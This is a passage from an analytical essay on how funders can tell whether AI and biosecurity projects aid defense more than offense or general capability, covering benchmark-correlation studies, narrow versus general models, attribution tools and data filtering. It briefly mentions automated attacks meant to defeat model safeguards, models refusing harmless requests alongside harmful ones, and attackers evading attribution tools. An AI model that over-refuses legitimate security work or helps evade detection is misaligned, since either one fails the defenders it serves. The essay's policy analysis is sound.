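| Vetted access | Absent | Opposed | Absent | Opposed | Absent | Absent |

The "implied" entries are judgments, and another reader might change a few. For instance, the foundation's interest in air cleaning suggests that it favors non-AI defenses, but Zaremba doesn't say he chose air cleaning for that reason.

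Almost nothing in the table concerns general capability. The programs that consider harm focus on attackers, and would probably approve the C-to-Rust translation model without asking what else it had learned. The Alignment Project's innovation criterion may even slightly favor gains in general capability, since other developers are more likely to copy a new training method than a routine application of an old one.

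### Dual-use rules in biology

American funders of biology screened for misuse well before these programs existed. Under the federal policy on dual-use research of concern, first issued in 2012, reviewers consider what an experiment can be expected to produce, regardless of the researcher's intent. They check whether it involves a listed pathogen or toxin and whether it could have one of several listed effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. If they also judge that someone could misapply the results with little modification, the researcher needs a plan to reduce the risk, which may change the experiment or how the results are shared.

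A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research, and told the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

A rule based on expected results would handle the self-spreading animal vaccine better than a ban on offensive purposes, because the vaccine's purpose is harmless. But reviewers can apply such a rule only if someone has already identified the dangerous results. None of the AI programs above has published a comparable list of training methods or model abilities.

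### Matheny's questions

Research managers often examine proposals using a standard set called the Heilmeier questions. Jason Matheny, a former director of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity who later led the RAND Corporation, added questions about how an adversary might use the result. Moulange relays two of them: how long a major rival state would take to weaponize the technology after learning about it, and how long a terrorist group would take with resources like those of Al Qaeda in the 2000s.

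The answer to both questions could be almost no time for the flaw-finding model, since its output is already a list of ways to break in. The classroom air filters contain nothing to weaponize. The questions separate these two proposals well, and to answer them the applicant has to name an adversary and commit to an estimate that others can dispute. The two answers can also differ, as they would for a technology that a state could exploit quickly but a small group could not.

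These questions work less well for the translation model, because an honest applicant could answer with a long period and never mention general capability. They also cover how long weaponization would take with the project, but a funder needs to know how much sooner the project makes it possible. If a terrorist group would need nine years with the grant, the grant saves it one year if it would otherwise have needed ten, and no time if it would have needed nine anyway.

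The estimates will also become outdated. A group with the resources Al Qaeda once had can now use AI models that did not exist then, so a project that looked safe against such a group in one year may look less safe two years later. A funder who relied on these questions would have to ask them again during a long grant, especially before the grantee published anything.

### Protein design and attribution

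Moulange uses the questions to argue that funders should sort technologies before anyone builds them. He calls protein design "defence-neutral", meaning it helps attackers and defenders about equally. It certainly makes both more capable, since a researcher can design a protein that makes a disease worse about as easily as one that blocks it.

Bostrom counted a neutral technology as an advantage if a responsible country developed it, but Moulange thinks neutral tools are not enough in biology because attackers start with the easier task. He draws on a RAND paper that identifies five asymmetries between the two sides, four of which favor the attacker:

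- A pathogen copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.
- One vial of a dangerous pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses.
- An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect humans, and defenders must prepare for all of them.
- An attacker can fail and try again until someone stops him, but defenders can't afford to miss even one pandemic.

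Defenders do have more money and better facilities, and they can mostly work in the open. But if a design tool improves vaccines and pathogens by the same amount, the attacker may still gain more in practice because of the other four asymmetries. This argument is persuasive for pandemics but weaker for a poison or a disease that doesn't spread, because the attacker can't rely on self-replication and defenders can survive an occasional failure.

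Moulange thinks attribution tools, by contrast, favor defense and give attackers no advantage. These tools examine a biological sequence to determine whether someone engineered it and, if so, where, ideally identifying the laboratory. An attacker who expects investigators to trace a pathogen back to him, with evidence good enough for a court, may decide not to release it.

That claim is probably too strong. An attacker with a copy of an attribution tool could use it as a verifier, altering his designs until it no longer identified them as engineered. He might also learn how to make his work resemble another laboratory's. Restricting the tool to investigators would reduce both risks. Attribution also does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or wants the credit for it. Even so, attackers would probably gain much less from an attribution tool than from one that designs proteins,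 and Moulange's ranking of the two seems right.

Moulange complains that researchers announce that a tool will speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers need it or whether it is better than what they already use. To check the defensive benefit, he also wants funders to confirm that the intended users want a tool, give them early versions, and measure how much it helps them. Researchers already run randomized trials of how much a language model helps undergraduates with laboratory biology, and he would like similar trials with expert defenders. SecureBio promises results in three days, which its funder can at least check. If vaccine developers never adopt a published design tool, its *b* is zero, and attackers can still download it.

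## Whether benchmarks can separate defense from general capability

A funder could use benchmarks to estimate what a project would add to general capability, because AI companies test most new models on dozens of them. If a model's score on an intrusion-detection test is easy to predict from its scores in mathematics and reading, the test may really be measuring general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check this for AI safety benchmarks. Two of its authors, Hendrycks and Mazeika, had earlier urged researchers to measure capability externalities.

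### The test in *Safetywashing*

Ren and colleagues began with 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They collected scores for 27 base models, which have only been pre-trained, and separately for 26 chat models, which developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions. They rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread, so that none counted for more just because its scores varied widely.

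They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's 12 scores to one. The method finds the weights that make a weighted sum of the scores differ as much as possible from model to model. If *x*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, the model's capability score is

cᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂xᵢ₁₂

where the squares of the weights add up to one. This component captured 78.3% of the variance in scores among base models and 70.8% among chat models. A model that did well on one of the tests usually did well on the others.

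Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They reversed scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. Capability benchmarks had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.68, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with the capability score is hardly distinct from a capability test. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

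The table gives some of their 2024 results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
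| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated text meant to defeat its safeguards | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for computer attacks | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological attacks | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with general capability. The results for WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, matter most to a funder worried about attackers. Correct answers lower the WMDP safety score, so its strong negative correlation with capability means that more capable models tended to give more correct answers that an attacker could use. In 2024, at least, a project that advanced general capability would probably also have advanced offensive knowledge.

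The choice of formula could determine whether a benchmark appears to separate defense from general capability. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same questions. Root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 because it mixes calibration with accuracy.

None of these benchmarks measures how well a model protects a network or detects an outbreak. Ren and colleagues left out anomaly detection, the safety topic closest to network defense, along with other areas that had no well-established benchmarks.

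### An example with six models

Suppose a funder has capability scores for six models and runs two defensive benchmarks on them. The first measures how many questions about a break-in at a company a model answers correctly when given the company's logs. The second measures how many harmless network events a model does not flag. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Capability score | Break-in questions, % correct | Harmless events left alone, % |
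|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.1 | 22 | 81 |
| B | −1.6 | 31 | 90 |
| C | −0.4 | 45 | 72 |
| D | 0.7 | 41 | 93 |
| E | 1.5 | 58 | 78 |
| F | 2.9 | 74 | 86 |

When there are no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. For six models, this is 1 − Σd²/35. On the break-in questions, only C and D are out of order, each by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.94. On the harmless events, Σd² is 34 and the correlation is 0.03. By Ren and colleagues' standard, the first benchmark mostly measures general capability and the second measures something else.

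Six models are far too few for that conclusion. If model E had left 95% of the harmless events alone instead of 78%, the second correlation would have been 0.43, which is no longer low. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with real data. Among seven models, a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks for AI agents suggested a trade-off, but with results for 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

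### How far one number goes

The research organization Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on newer benchmarks after Google released Gemini 3. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance, a smaller share than in *Safetywashing*. A second component barely stands out from noise. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which did well on tasks that require using a computer but less well on vision and advanced mathematics.

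A separate analysis by Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases tend to show higher correlations, because a very old model ranks below a new one on almost any test. Differences in model size may also have raised the correlations in *Safetywashing*, where the chat models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred billion. A funder comparing current models needs to know whether a defensive benchmark correlates with capability within that much narrower group.

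Getting enough models is easier than it used to be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method, now used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, that puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

### Repeats of the test in 2026

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large follow-up. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or uninformative rankings, and checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior, so more capable models tended to do worse on those benchmarks. The overall findings held both for models released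 before October 2024 and for later ones.

They also found that benchmarks scored by the same method resembled each other more than benchmarks with the same stated purpose did, especially when another language model graded the answers. A multiple-choice test of defensive knowledge might therefore correlate with general capability partly because most capability tests are also multiple-choice.

Wang and colleagues also warn, as with calibration, that a defensive benchmark can look independent of general capability because its scoring formula lets a useless tool do well. In R-Judge, which they audited, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and labels each as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's headline metric combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" labels are right. Scores on that metric had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard test of general knowledge.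 The correlation was 0.16 when they counted only how many harmless records a model passed as harmless, but a model that called everything safe would get a perfect score on that measure. The invented benchmark of harmless network events has the same flaw, since a model that never raised an alarm would score 100%.

Safety can't be reduced to one number either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance, while three factors together explained 77%. The models best at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones. This matters for security because a defender's question about a flaw often looks just like an attacker's.

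### Cyber defense and biodefense

No published study appears to have run the full test on a cyber-defense or biodefense benchmark. In computer security, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) comes closest. It tested the same models on an offensive benchmark, Cybench, and a defensive one, BOTS v1. In Cybench, a model solves hacking puzzles by finding a hidden string. In BOTS v1, it uses the logs of a fictional company to work out what happened in a website defacement and a ransomware attack.

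GPT-5.5 did best at hacking, solving 94.1% of the puzzles, but came sixth of eight models in the investigation. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the investigation and came fourth at hacking. Across the eight models, the published offense and defense scores have a rank correlation of −0.38. Without GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which refused at least 90% of the hacking attempts, the correlation is −0.26. With so few models, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

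Spending more on each task also affected the two benchmarks differently. When Kassianik and colleagues raised the limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per puzzle, its success rate rose from 76.1% to 86.4%. Doubling its limit on the investigation, from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. They think defensive success depends more on choosing searches well than on reasoning for longer. This is suggestive, but some models could answer many of the investigation questions from memory because the logs have been public since 2017. Kassianik and colleagues also did not compare either benchmark with a general capability score.

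The refusals would distort any such comparison. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused on every attempt, and a funder who took that score as a measure of hacking skill might conclude that hacking skill has little to do with general capability.

Other cyber benchmarks don't settle whether defense can be separated from general capability. Larger models generally did better on *DefenderBench* (2025), where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 63.9 and the smallest version of the same model scored 47.5. But the overall score averages in simulated attacks, so it doesn't measure defense alone. *BountyBench* (2025) would be a better starting point because it measures attack and defense on the same set of real software systems.

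Even within offense, skills may advance separately. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a big jump in exploiting software flaws, but it is unclear whether the model was ahead of the trend in discovering them.

In biology, benchmarks with "biosecurity" in the title tend to measure abilities that could be misused. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do biological work that is useful for both research and misuse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models with higher capability scores made fewer errors on laboratory protocols. Those scores included other biology tests, which probably made the correlation look stronger than it would have been with general capability alone. Neither paper shows whether a model that is better at spotting an outbreak must also be more capable in general.

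### From a correlation to a grant

Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should let general progress improve the safety properties that correlate highly with general capability, and should work on problems that will persist. By that reasoning, a grant to raise scores on the invented break-in questions would add little.

This is a reasonable presumption, but it can fail in several ways. A rank correlation measures whether two sets of scores rank the models similarly, not how good the models are. The correlation would still be 0.94 if every score in the break-in column were a tenth as large, even though the best model would then be useless to an investigator. General progress may also arrive too late, as Forethought argued about defenses that must be in place before the attack they counter. And a hospital with nobody to install and run the model gains nothing from it.

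Nobody knows why one number explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers the pattern in Claude's scores weak evidence for the contingent world, and thinks the heavy investment in specialized training data may be stronger evidence.

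What a funder should conclude from a high correlation depends on whether the world is deep or contingent. In a deep world, the next model would have the defensive skill without dedicated funding, and training a model to be much better at defense would make it better at everything else. In a contingent world, models would gain the skill only if someone paid for it, and the training would improve general capability less. A high correlation is therefore a good reason to refuse a grant in a deep world, but in a contingent world it shows only that developers have been paying for the skill so far, and they might not do so for a defense that few customers buy.

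A low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes existing models, not the project's methods. Suppose a team trains model C on a vast set of programming and log-reading problems. The model now leaves 92% of harmless events alone, up from 72%, but its capability score has also risen from −0.4 to 0.9. The team could not have predicted this from the correlation of 0.03 among the original models. Conversely, a team could improve the break-in score by teaching a model one company's log format, with almost no effect on its mathematics or general programming.

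The funder would get better evidence by measuring how the method itself changes capability scores, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. That measurement still wouldn't show what other developers learn from the method, or what happens if someone uses the benchmark as a training signal.

Strong negative correlations are easier to interpret. If models become more sycophantic or learn more about weapons as they improve, general progress is making the problem worse, so the funder has less reason to expect the problem to go away on its own.

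### Offense and defense on different scales

Even with perfect benchmarks, a funder couldn't subtract an offensive score from a defensive one to find a project's net effect. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that offense and defense need not share a performance scale. One model may help attackers because it is slightly better at discovering flaws, while another may help defenders because it is better at writing repairs or detecting intrusions. The outcome depends on how these skills interact, so a project that adds five points to both a defensive and an offensive benchmark isn't necessarily neutral.

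Some harms depend mainly on whether a model's score passes a threshold. If a model needs a score of 60 before it can guide a novice through an attack, an increase from 58 to 61 matters more than one from 20 to 40. Other quantities, such as the number of targets an attacker can reach, have no upper limit. A defender's detection rate can't exceed 100%, but the last few points may matter most. A filter that goes from catching 98% of fraudulent emails to catching 99% lets through half as many.

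Gaining those last points through general progress also takes a lot of compute. Fogelson and colleagues use a simplified model in which a task succeeds only if every step does, and each step becomes more reliable as training compute grows. In this model, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. So a defensive benchmark could track general capability almost perfectly while the improvement defenders need is still far off.

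They also show that if performance has an upper limit, cheap models eventually catch up with expensive ones, provided that cheap models keep benefiting from better hardware and training methods. This applies as much to an attack that needs only a fixed level of skill as to a defense, so it doesn't determine which side gains. Fogelson and colleagues caution that people often design metrics without asking how much a given improvement is worth. A funder would have to ask that about both benchmarks before comparing them.

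## Comparisons of narrow and general models

Benchmark scores are of little use for predicting what a particular project will add to general capability. A funder might therefore prefer to pay only for narrow models, a rule that can be applied without scores. This rule is harder to apply than it sounds because people use "narrow" to mean three quite different things.

### Three kinds of narrow model

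Developers can train a model from scratch on one kind of data, such as DNA sequences. A model trained only on DNA can't write an essay or a program, because its training data contains no English or computer code. Its design may still come from a general model. METAGENE-1, a model for detecting pathogens, copies the internal design of Meta's language model Llama 2 so that its developers could use software already written for language models. But it uses none of Llama 2's parameters, and its performance doesn't depend on further improvements in language models.

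Developers can also fine-tune a general model, called the base, for one task. The fine-tuned model usually keeps much of what the base learned about language, facts and code, so "narrow" describes its purpose better than its skills. Its quality depends on the base, and its developers have to repeat their work whenever a much better base appears, which happens often. In tests of cyber skills, UK AISI found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

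A large model (the teacher) can train a small one (the student) through distillation, either by writing answers for it to imitate or by scoring its attempts. If the teacher is a frontier model, the student depends directly on progress in general models, because a better teacher can teach it more. The student is narrow if it has learned only a task such as labeling emails, but it is a small general model if it has learned from answers to every kind of question.

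This dependence is not harmful in itself, but the funder's concern is whether the project also advances AI in general. Work on a model trained only on DNA does little to improve language models, whereas a team that fine-tunes a language model may discover a training method that improves others too. The hypothetical C-to-Rust translation model does only one job, so it looks narrow in a grant application, but it carries this risk because it is a large language model being trained to program.

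### A model trained on wastewater

In *METAGENE-1*, Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025) describe a model built from scratch for pandemic monitoring. Their partners collected sewage over six months, mainly in cities in California and Missouri, and sequenced the DNA and RNA in it. This produced more than 1.5 trillion base pairs (letters of genetic code), in fragments that were mostly 100 to 300 base pairs long. About 55% of the fragments came from bacteria and 2% from viruses, while 41% matched nothing in the reference database. Liu and colleagues used 32 Nvidia H100 chips to train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the next piece of each fragment, much as a language model predicts the next word.

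The METAGENE-1 paper also tests whether the model can distinguish fragments of human-infecting viruses from other fragments. Each of its four datasets has 1,600 examples for fine-tuning and 2,000 for testing, drawn from batches of sewage sequences kept out of pretraining. Four older genomic models received the same examples. METAGENE-1 averaged 92.96 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The best older model, DNABERT-2, averaged 87.92, and the weakest averaged 79.02.

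The result suggests that training on data that match the task helps, though the competing models were also smaller. It doesn't show that a narrow model beats a general one, since all five models handle only genetic sequences. Liu and colleagues took their labels from existing methods that match fragments against known viruses, so a high score doesn't prove that the model would detect a previously unknown virus.

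In a more direct test on unfamiliar sequences, Liu and colleagues flagged any fragment that the model predicted badly, on the theory that it must be unlike ordinary sewage. This separated sewage from human DNA, mouse DNA and random sequences quite well, but a new respiratory virus might resemble ordinary sewage much more than mouse DNA does.

METAGENE-1 also has uses beyond sewage. After a second stage of training that added sequences from humans and other species, it had the top score on 13 of 28 tasks in a standard genomics benchmark. Liu and colleagues think it could serve as a general-purpose model of genetic sequences. It is narrow compared with a chatbot but broad compared with a laboratory test for one virus, so a funder who asks for a "narrow model" would have to say what it should be narrower than.

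Before publishing METAGENE-1's parameters, Liu and colleagues considered whether someone could use the model to design dangerous sequences. They judged the risk minimal because others had already released genomic models as large, and because they considered METAGENE-1 "tailored for detection, not design". It was trained on short fragments and can process only 512 tokens, or pieces of sequence, at a time, which limits its use for design. It also can't follow complex instructions as a chatbot can, because its only input is genetic sequence.

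These are good reasons for releasing this version. By Liu and colleagues' figures, a token covers about 4.6 base pairs on average, so the model can process roughly 2,300 base pairs at once, while a coronavirus genome has about 30,000. But a model that predicts the next piece of a sequence can also produce sequences. The protection comes from the model's limits rather than its purpose, and a successor may not have the same limits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models bring additional risks, and they commit to testing future versions for misuse before any open release. Their argument from existing models concerns how much this release adds to what is already available, so it wouldn't help a team about to release the most capable genomic model yet.

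### Cisco's security model

The network equipment company Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B, a fine-tuned general model, by continuing the pre-training of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a curated collection of security text. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) reports that the model matched both OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on certain security tasks.

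Cisco later trained a version that reasons step by step. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares it with larger general models on CTIBench, a benchmark about cyber threats. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two CTIBench tasks. The figures for the general 8B model are calculated from Cisco's reported gains over it.

| Model | Matching a software flaw to its underlying type of weakness | Multiple-choice questions |
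|---|---|---|
| General, 8B (Llama 3.1) | 53.1 | 60.8 |
| Cisco's specialist, 8B | 75.3 | 69.1 |
| General, 70B (Llama 3.3) | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| General, 120B (GPT-OSS) | 71.2 | 71.4 |

Specialization improved the small model's performance about as much as a ninefold increase in size, and more on one task. The gain was larger for matching flaws to weaknesses, which requires learning a fixed set of categories, than for answering general questions about threats. But Cisco, the developer, ran these tests itself, and neither of the larger models was at the frontier when it published the results in January 2026.

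Foundation-Sec-8B is also not narrow by the test's standard. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) presents the chat version's competitive scores on general instruction-following as an advantage. A funder who insisted on a model that does little besides cybersecurity would have to reject it. But Meta had already made that general ability freely available, so Cisco probably added little to general capability.

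### Specialists and frontier models in 2026

*DefenderBench* and the other cyber benchmarks discussed earlier mostly compare general models with each other. A few recent studies compare specialized models with frontier models on defensive tasks.

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a tool that sorts documents into 51 fixed subcategories. A specialist model fine-tuned from Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight general model, beat frontier models by 15 to 20 percentage points on the main benchmark and by 7.4 points on real data. It also beat its base model by 8.7 points at choosing the broad category and by 29.2 points at keeping to the listed subcategories. GPT-5 sometimes made up subcategories.

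The specialist's lead therefore came more from learning the list than from understanding documents better. Software that forced a general model to choose from the list might close part of the gap. An organization that can't send sensitive documents to an outside company would still have reason to prefer a model on its own computers.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested six frontier models and two specialists on finding flaws. When the frontier models examined source code, 10% to 50% of their results were false positives, depending on the model. When they probed web applications from outside, they covered only 4% to 8% of the known flaws, while specialized agents detected more than half of the flaws in individual families. The paper argues for specialized models, but the agents also followed a structured testing method, and the most elaborate setup confirmed each finding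 in a separate step. A general model with the same method and checks might have done much better, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from specialized training.

In April 2026 people argued over whether model size matters for finding software flaws. Anthropic had publicized flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model available only to selected partners. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, gave the relevant pieces of code to smaller and cheaper models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight models he tried caught a memory flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort concludes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage lies in the system that experts build around a model, though his company sells such a system.

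*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that recognizing a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than searching a large program for it, and that people cited Fort's result as showing more than it did. A commenter on another post, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, counted 18 correct alarms in 18 trials on flawed code, but also 12 false alarms in 18 trials on harmless code. At those rates, in a program of 10,000 such pieces, 20 of them flawed, a model would flag all 20 flawed pieces and about 6,650 harmless ones. Maintainers would have to examine more than 330 false alarms for each real flaw. Eighteen trials are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that cheap models need a good way to filter out false alarms.

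Fort's models were small but not specialized, which is the useful part of this dispute for a funder. If he is right about the surrounding system, a project could improve defense considerably by building that system without changing the model.

### Tracing engineered DNA

Attribution tools are among the narrowest models in biosecurity. Moulange ranked them above protein design because they favor defense. A genetic engineer can get the same result in many ways, and *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* explains that training, habit and available resources influence which ones the engineer chooses. Together, the choices form a signature that a program can learn to recognize.

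*Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (Nielsen and Voigt, 2018) trained a neural network on 42,364 plasmids (small loops of DNA) from a public repository. The network correctly identified a plasmid's laboratory of origin 48% of the time. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) reached 70% with a different kind of network. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) reached 76% without machine learning, by comparing each plasmid with sequences that laboratories had already deposited.

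*Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports on a public competition to identify which laboratory each plasmid came from. The dataset had 81,833 plasmids and 1,314 possible answers, one of which pooled all the laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids. The winning team's first guess was right 81.9% of the time, and its first ten guesses included the right answer 94.9% of the time. The third-place team used no neural network. Its program needed 0.66 hours on an ordinary processor, while similarly accurate deep-learning programs needed more than 40 hours on graphics chips. The third-place team's first ten guesses included the right answer at least 93% of the time, but it was considerably worse at getting the first guess right.

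A grant for this work would add essentially nothing to general capability, and the third-place program shows that a funder may not need to pay for much AI. It is less clear how much the tools would help in a real investigation. Crook and colleagues warn that the competition was a highly simplified version of the problem, because its plasmids were broadly similar and came from a well-kept database with their authors' names attached. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to have deposited samples there. Most of the winning programs were also badly calibrated, so an investigator couldn't rely on the probabilities they gave.

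### Leaving data out

Developers can also limit a model by removing a subject from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered to remove documents about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training.

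The filtered models did much worse on WMDP's biology questions, and scored at chance level when they couldn't compare the multiple-choice answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities such as common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. The effects of filtering have generally withstood retraining far better than safeguards added to a finished model, but they aren't permanent, and a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it.

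In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a DNA model they trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs from every domain of life. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As they intended, the model predicted the sequences of those viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with the mutations' measured effects. They then released the model's parameters, code and training data publicly.

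*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) takes this as evidence that the choice of data shapes what a biological model can do. It advises evaluators to consider what a model could plausibly do with more data, as well as what it can do when tested.

A funder who wants a model that detects a pathogen can't also require its developers to leave that pathogen out of the training data. METAGENE-1, for example, has to recognize human viruses, so its developers couldn't exclude them. Leaving data out suits a general model whose users rarely need the dangerous subject, or a biological model meant for something else, such as predicting which human mutations cause disease.

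The filter also does not limit general capability. O'Brien and colleagues' models are still general language models, though less useful to someone planning a biological attack. The filter would not help a funder who mainly fears faster progress in AI.

The international consensus on AI safety research priorities from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore uses "limited generality" in a similar way. Its contributors, more than 100 people from 13 countries, say that risk generally rises with a system's autonomy, its generality and its intelligence within a domain, and that systems with all three are the hardest to control. They consider AlphaFold easy to control because it is very capable in one domain but has no autonomy or generality. They expect the same of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver, because it could do little besides drive.

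This is a sound argument about AI escaping human control, but it doesn't cover misuse, which was Corsi and colleagues' worry about AlphaFold, because a system that obeys its user perfectly will also obey an attacker. To limit generality, the contributors propose machine unlearning, which suppresses a finished model's abilities in chosen high-risk areas but also prevents some good uses. A chatbot that has unlearned biological hazards can still program, translate and plan, so it is a general model without one dangerous specialty, which is almost the opposite of a narrow model.

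### Where the test gives the wrong answer

Some narrow models are dangerous in their own field. *CTO* (2026) presents alias3-micro, a security model with about 4 billion parameters, distilled from a small open-weight Qwen model. It solved 21.1% of 171 steps from Cybench's hacking puzzles (about 36), compared with 7.6% (about 13) for its base model. The same parameters can also be used to classify files as suspicious or requests as attacks. Its developers intend it for authorized defensive and offensive work.

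A funder who checked only for narrowness would approve this project, even though specialization nearly tripled the model's hacking score. The model's small size could add to the risk by making it easier to spread. In biology, Evo 2 is also narrow, but Brixi and colleagues still thought it worth limiting what it learned about viruses. Other researchers have used a model that predicts toxicity to design harmful molecules.

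The test can also reject harmless projects. Suppose a hospital pays for access to a frontier model, one of the most general systems in existence, and uses it to sort suspicious emails reported by staff. The hospital doesn't train the model, so it contributes nothing to the model's development apart from its fees and anything the developer learns from its data.

A funder would do better to ask what the project trains, and what the trained model can do that no available model could do before. The hospital doesn't train a model. Cisco trained one, but Llama could already do most of what it can do outside security. By this standard, alias3-micro needs a close look because its developers say it outperforms every open model of similar size at hacking tasks. The C-to-Rust model also needs a close look because its developers hope it will program better than its base model.

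Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note, proposes restricting AI development by particular abilities rather than by breadth. An international project would control the largest training runs aimed at automating AI research or producing potentially catastrophic technologies, while governments would encourage helpful abilities such as forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation. The hope is that AI becomes superhuman in those areas before general systems reach that level, as has already happened in chess and Go. But advising on policy, unlike playing chess, requires some understanding of nearly everything. According to the note, outsiders might also fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

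### Whether general models are overtaking narrow ones

If general models become better than narrow ones at most defensive tasks, a funder who insists on narrow models will fund weaker defenses. The evidence so far on which kind performs better is mixed.

Specialized models still outperform general ones on some tasks. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) compared ways to predict which mutations in one human gene cause an inherited disease of the blood vessels. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one. A model built for that gene scored 0.925, and AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of mutations in proteins, scored 0.935. Evo 2, which has much broader training, scored 0.708. However, the comparison covered just 39 mutations, 11 of them apparently harmless, and it used the smaller version of Evo 2 with no training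 on the gene.

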